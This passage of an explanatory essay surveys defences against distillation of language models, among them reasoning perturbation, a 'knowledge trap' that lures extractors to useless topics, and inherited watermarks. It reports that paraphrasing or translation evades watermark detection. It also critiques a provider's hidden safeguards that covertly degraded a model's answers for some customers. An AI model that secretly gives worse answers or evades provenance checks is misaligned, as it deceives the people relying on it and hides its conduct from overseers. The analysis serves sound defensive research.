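The provider's main model then chooses x with a probability proportional to

P(x) × exp(λΔ(x))

Here P(x) is the probability the main model would normally give the token, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the main model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% and harm scores of 0 and 1. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.09, so the second token's probability rises from 40% to 64%. A reader may not notice the change if both tokens make sense in the sentence.

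The same formula can produce nonsense. A token with a normal probability of 0.1% but a harm score of 8 would get a weight of about 3, more than the other two combined. Hartman and colleagues, who include Yash Savani, one of the method's inventors, write that the method often makes reasoning ungrammatical, and give an example containing the phrase "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". A lower λ reduces this problem but also weakens the defence. The defence may also be weak against a surrogate that learns differently from the proxy.

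Another method, DOGe, retrains the model's last layer to produce reasoning that is hard to learn from. Hartman and colleagues found that this reasoning looked plausible at first but was hard for a person to follow.

### Altering a few sentences of the reasoning

Hartman and colleagues' own method, TraceGuard, changes only a few sentences. It builds on research showing that some sentences influence the outcome of a chain of reasoning far more than others. The influential sentences are mostly those that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake." Routine calculations matter less because they carry out an earlier decision.

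TraceGuard finds the influential sentences by searching for words that often mark a change of direction. Without needing a proxy student, it alters these sentences to disrupt the reasoning a surrogate would learn from, and leaves the final answer unchanged. In the researchers' tests, surrogates learned less from the altered reasoning than from the original, and TraceGuard was competitive with antidistillation sampling on measures of how easy the changes were to detect.

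The researchers use a simplified case to explain why fewer changes should be harder to notice. If a provider adds random noise of variance σ² to the model's scores at k positions, the expected difference between the altered and original probabilities is at most

kσ²/2

The difference is measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Changing 50 tokens instead of 5,000 lowers the upper limit on this divergence by a factor of 100. But the upper limit does not show how detectable the changes are. Evidence also accumulates across answers, so a distiller who collects 10,000 answers with 50 altered tokens each has half a million altered tokens to examine.

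The researchers argue that the influential sentences add little substance to a solution, but those sentences may matter to someone checking the work. If a model calculates a dose, notices an error and calculates it again, removing the sentence about the error leaves two conflicting doses with no explanation.

### Leading an attacker towards useless facts

An operator can also try to waste an attacker's questions. Dai and Dong (2026) describe one such defence, *Knowledge Trap*, in *Let Them Steal*. It uses true facts that have almost no practical value, whereas a decoy document contains invented ones. In medicine, these true facts include ones about obsolete theories such as humoral pathology, which explained disease as an imbalance of bodily fluids.

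To build the trap, Dai and Dong had a language model suggest such topics, then trained a small test model on each. They kept only topics that barely changed the test model's score on the tasks they wanted to protect. They linked 1,500 topics in each field into a network where the answer about each topic mentions three others.

The operator then gives each question a suspicion score, which starts at 0.20. The score rises by 0.15 if the question has at least eight tokens, by up to another 0.15 for words such as "define", "explain" and "which", and by up to 0.35 with the number of questions in the session. If the score exceeds 0.6, the operator adds a sentence mentioning one of the useless topics to the model's normal answer. An attacker who bases new questions on things mentioned in earlier answers may ask about that topic, receive three more topics and move further into the trap.

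Dai and Dong tested this on GPT-4.1 with medical, financial and legal questions. The method reduced the surrogate's agreement with GPT-4.1 by an average of 6.2%, without lowering accuracy for legitimate users. The effect is small, and it depends on the attacker basing new questions on earlier answers. An attacker with a fixed list of questions gets an irrelevant sentence but still asks the next question on the list. Attackers can also delay the trap by spreading questions across sessions.

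The paper also presents a mathematical guarantee that looks too strong. If the attacker has F other topics to choose from, and the operator adds k trap topics, the share of the next n questions that fall into the trap should be at least

1 − (1 − k/(F + k))^n

With F = 97, k = 3 and n = 100, the formula gives 95%. But this is the probability of choosing a trap topic at least once in 100 random draws, not the share of questions spent on trap topics. Even an attacker who chose at random until entering the trap, and then never left, would spend only about 69% of the questions in the trap on average.

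The suspicion score can easily flag an honest user. If the operator sets it for an expected attack of 100 questions, a medical student who writes full-sentence questions with words like "explain" could cross the threshold after about 15. The added topic is real, but the sentence introducing it may mislead. In one template, a mechanism "shares similarities with" the obsolete idea, which "offers a complementary perspective". A student could reasonably conclude that humoral pathology helps explain kidney failure, and a multiple-choice accuracy test would not detect that harm.

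### A watermark that a surrogate inherits

A watermark leaves an answer useful but may let the provider recognise a surrogate later. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red". The provider slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before sampling the next token. A surrogate trained on enough of these answers may learn to favour the same tokens, and a test called Radioactivity checks for this preference.

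The provider has the suspect model write n tokens and counts the green ones, g. A model that never learned from the watermarked text should choose green tokens about half the time. The provider measures how far the count departs from half with

z = (g − n/2) / (√n/2)

If 560 of 1,000 tokens are green, z is about 3.8. A model without the watermark would score this high by chance about once in 13,500 tests, assuming the tokens are independent. Surrogates often repeat themselves, so the provider has to count each repeated sequence only once.

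Even a strong signal is evidence only that the suspect model was trained on watermarked text, or on text from another model trained on it. It does not prove theft. Customers publish model answers on websites, and another company may train on those pages without using the provider's API. It could also have trained on the output of a model that someone else had copied. The provider still needs account records to show who collected the answers.

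### What worked against which extraction method

The October benchmark tested these approaches with its pair of Qwen models, training each surrogate on 1,000 answers. Antidistillation sampling impaired copying by QEDKS, which generates its own questions, but had little effect on SeqKD or SODA, which draw questions from a fixed pool. DOGe also gave mixed results. Trace Rewriting, which rewrites the model's reasoning after generation, impaired copying more consistently, but only modestly.

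Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each method uses the answers, since a change that spoils one kind of training may hardly affect another. The benchmark may also understate these defences' effectiveness, because they mainly target long reasoning and it relied mostly on ordinary chat requests.

The provider can't choose which method an attacker uses, so a defence that works only against QEDKS can fail against plain training on the answers.

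The signals that copies inherit were unreliable too. Besides Radioactivity, the benchmark tested ADFP and GINSEW, which hides a regular wave in the model's word probabilities. GINSEW distinguished copies most clearly when the attacker used QEDKS. ADFP often produced no signal, and Radioactivity's score sometimes moved in the wrong direction. DuFFin adds no signal and instead compares the suspect model's and the victim's answers to a set of test questions. It also recognised copies made with QEDKS, but not those made with SeqKD or SODA.

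The researchers then rewrote the marked answers before training SeqKD surrogates on them. One program paraphrased the text, and another translated it into French and back. Each cell shows the surrogate's accuracy, then its fidelity to the victim. For comparison, a surrogate trained on unmarked answers had an accuracy of 58.3% and a fidelity of 0.374.

| Signal | Answers not rewritten | Paraphrased | Translated and back |
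|---|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.3%, 0.325 | 56.7%, 0.140 | 48.9%, 0.035 |
| GINSEW | 56.3%, 0.376 | 56.2%, 0.167 | 51.1%, 0.047 |
| Radioactivity | 58.1%, 0.377 | 56.1%, 0.173 | 48.6%, 0.088 |

Paraphrasing and translation both weakened Radioactivity's signal, and translation weakened it more. The experiment provides little evidence about whether rewriting evades ADFP or GINSEW, because before rewriting, the surrogates had not inherited ADFP's signal and GINSEW's score was no higher than for an unmarked copy. Paraphrasing even raised GINSEW's score.

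Paraphrasing the Radioactivity answers reduced accuracy by only two points but cut fidelity by more than half. An attacker who wants a capable model might accept that, but one who wants a close copy for studying the victim's weaknesses might not. Translating the answers instead reduced accuracy by more than nine points, a serious loss for either attacker. The paraphrasing program, DIPPER, dates from 2023, and a newer language model might preserve more of the useful content.

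### Degrading answers without telling the customer

The US government's September advisory recommends subtly altering answers when a company suspects distillation. In June 2026, Anthropic tried something similar for a different purpose, giving Claude Fable 5 hidden safeguards that made its answers less effective when customers used it to develop frontier AI models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The model's safeguards against distillation, however, were visible to users.

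The hidden safeguards provoked a backlash, and Anthropic soon reversed its decision to hide them. Fortune (2026) quotes its announcement that flagged requests would visibly switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would give a reason for any refusal. The company kept the restriction and defended it partly on national security grounds. The episode shows that customers may object to secrecy even when a measure affects few of them, but not how well secret changes work against distillers.

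There is also little evidence that subtle changes would do enough damage. In the benchmark, the strongest effect of antidistillation sampling was limited to one extraction method. Several of the accused companies allegedly run quality tests, which can catch wrong code or a wrong sum but are less likely to catch a correct answer with altered reasoning.

When a provider wrongly suspects a customer, secretly giving worse answers does more harm than refusing to answer. A customer who is refused can appeal, rephrase the question or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives worse code may put it into a product and spend days looking for the fault. In medicine or engineering, a worse answer may harm someone other than the customer.

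Suppose that three quarters of flagged requests come from distillers, and that a wrongful refusal costs an honest customer $2, while a hidden fault in an answer costs $500 in an engineer's time. To outweigh the harm to honest customers, refusing a distiller's request would have to be worth at least 67 cents. Secretly degrading the answer would have to be worth at least $167, and few individual answers are worth that much as training data.

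Secrecy also makes the provider's mistakes harder to find. When customers are wrongly blocked, they complain, which helps the provider estimate and reduce its false positive rate. Customers who do not know they have been flagged can only complain that the model seems worse. Other customers may start to wonder whether every bad answer is deliberate.

Degrading every answer an account receives can harm people who aren't copying the model, even when the provider is right to suspect the account. Resellers mix extraction requests with those of ordinary programmers, who then get worse answers too. These programmers may be breaking the provider's terms by using a reseller, but that hardly justifies giving them faulty code.

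Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that a visible refusal shows distillers which account the provider has identified, so they can immediately move to another. If the provider secretly changes the answers instead and distillers don't notice, they may spend weeks paying for poor training data. Hartman and colleagues account for detectability in their design because attackers who recognise a defence can adapt to it. Defenders of secrecy can also argue that copied models may lack the original's safeguards against misuse, so the possible harm goes beyond lost sales. Methods such as TraceGuard are also designed to leave the final answer correct, which makes a mistake much less costly than the $500 in the example.

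This reply supports altering a model's displayed reasoning more than it supports altering answers people rely on. A provider could announce that it sometimes changes displayed reasoning, without revealing which accounts it suspects. Customers who need the exact reasoning could then choose another service or ask for a verified exemption. The announcement would not help a wrongly suspected customer discover the mistake, so the provider would still need to review each case promptly, limit how long the changes last, and tell the customer if the suspicion proves false.

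A provider that summarises the model's reasoning for all users, or watermarks every answer, doesn't have to decide who is a distiller and so avoids misidentifying anyone. When a provider acts on suspicion, openly refusing is usually fairer than giving a worse answer, and it takes less compute.
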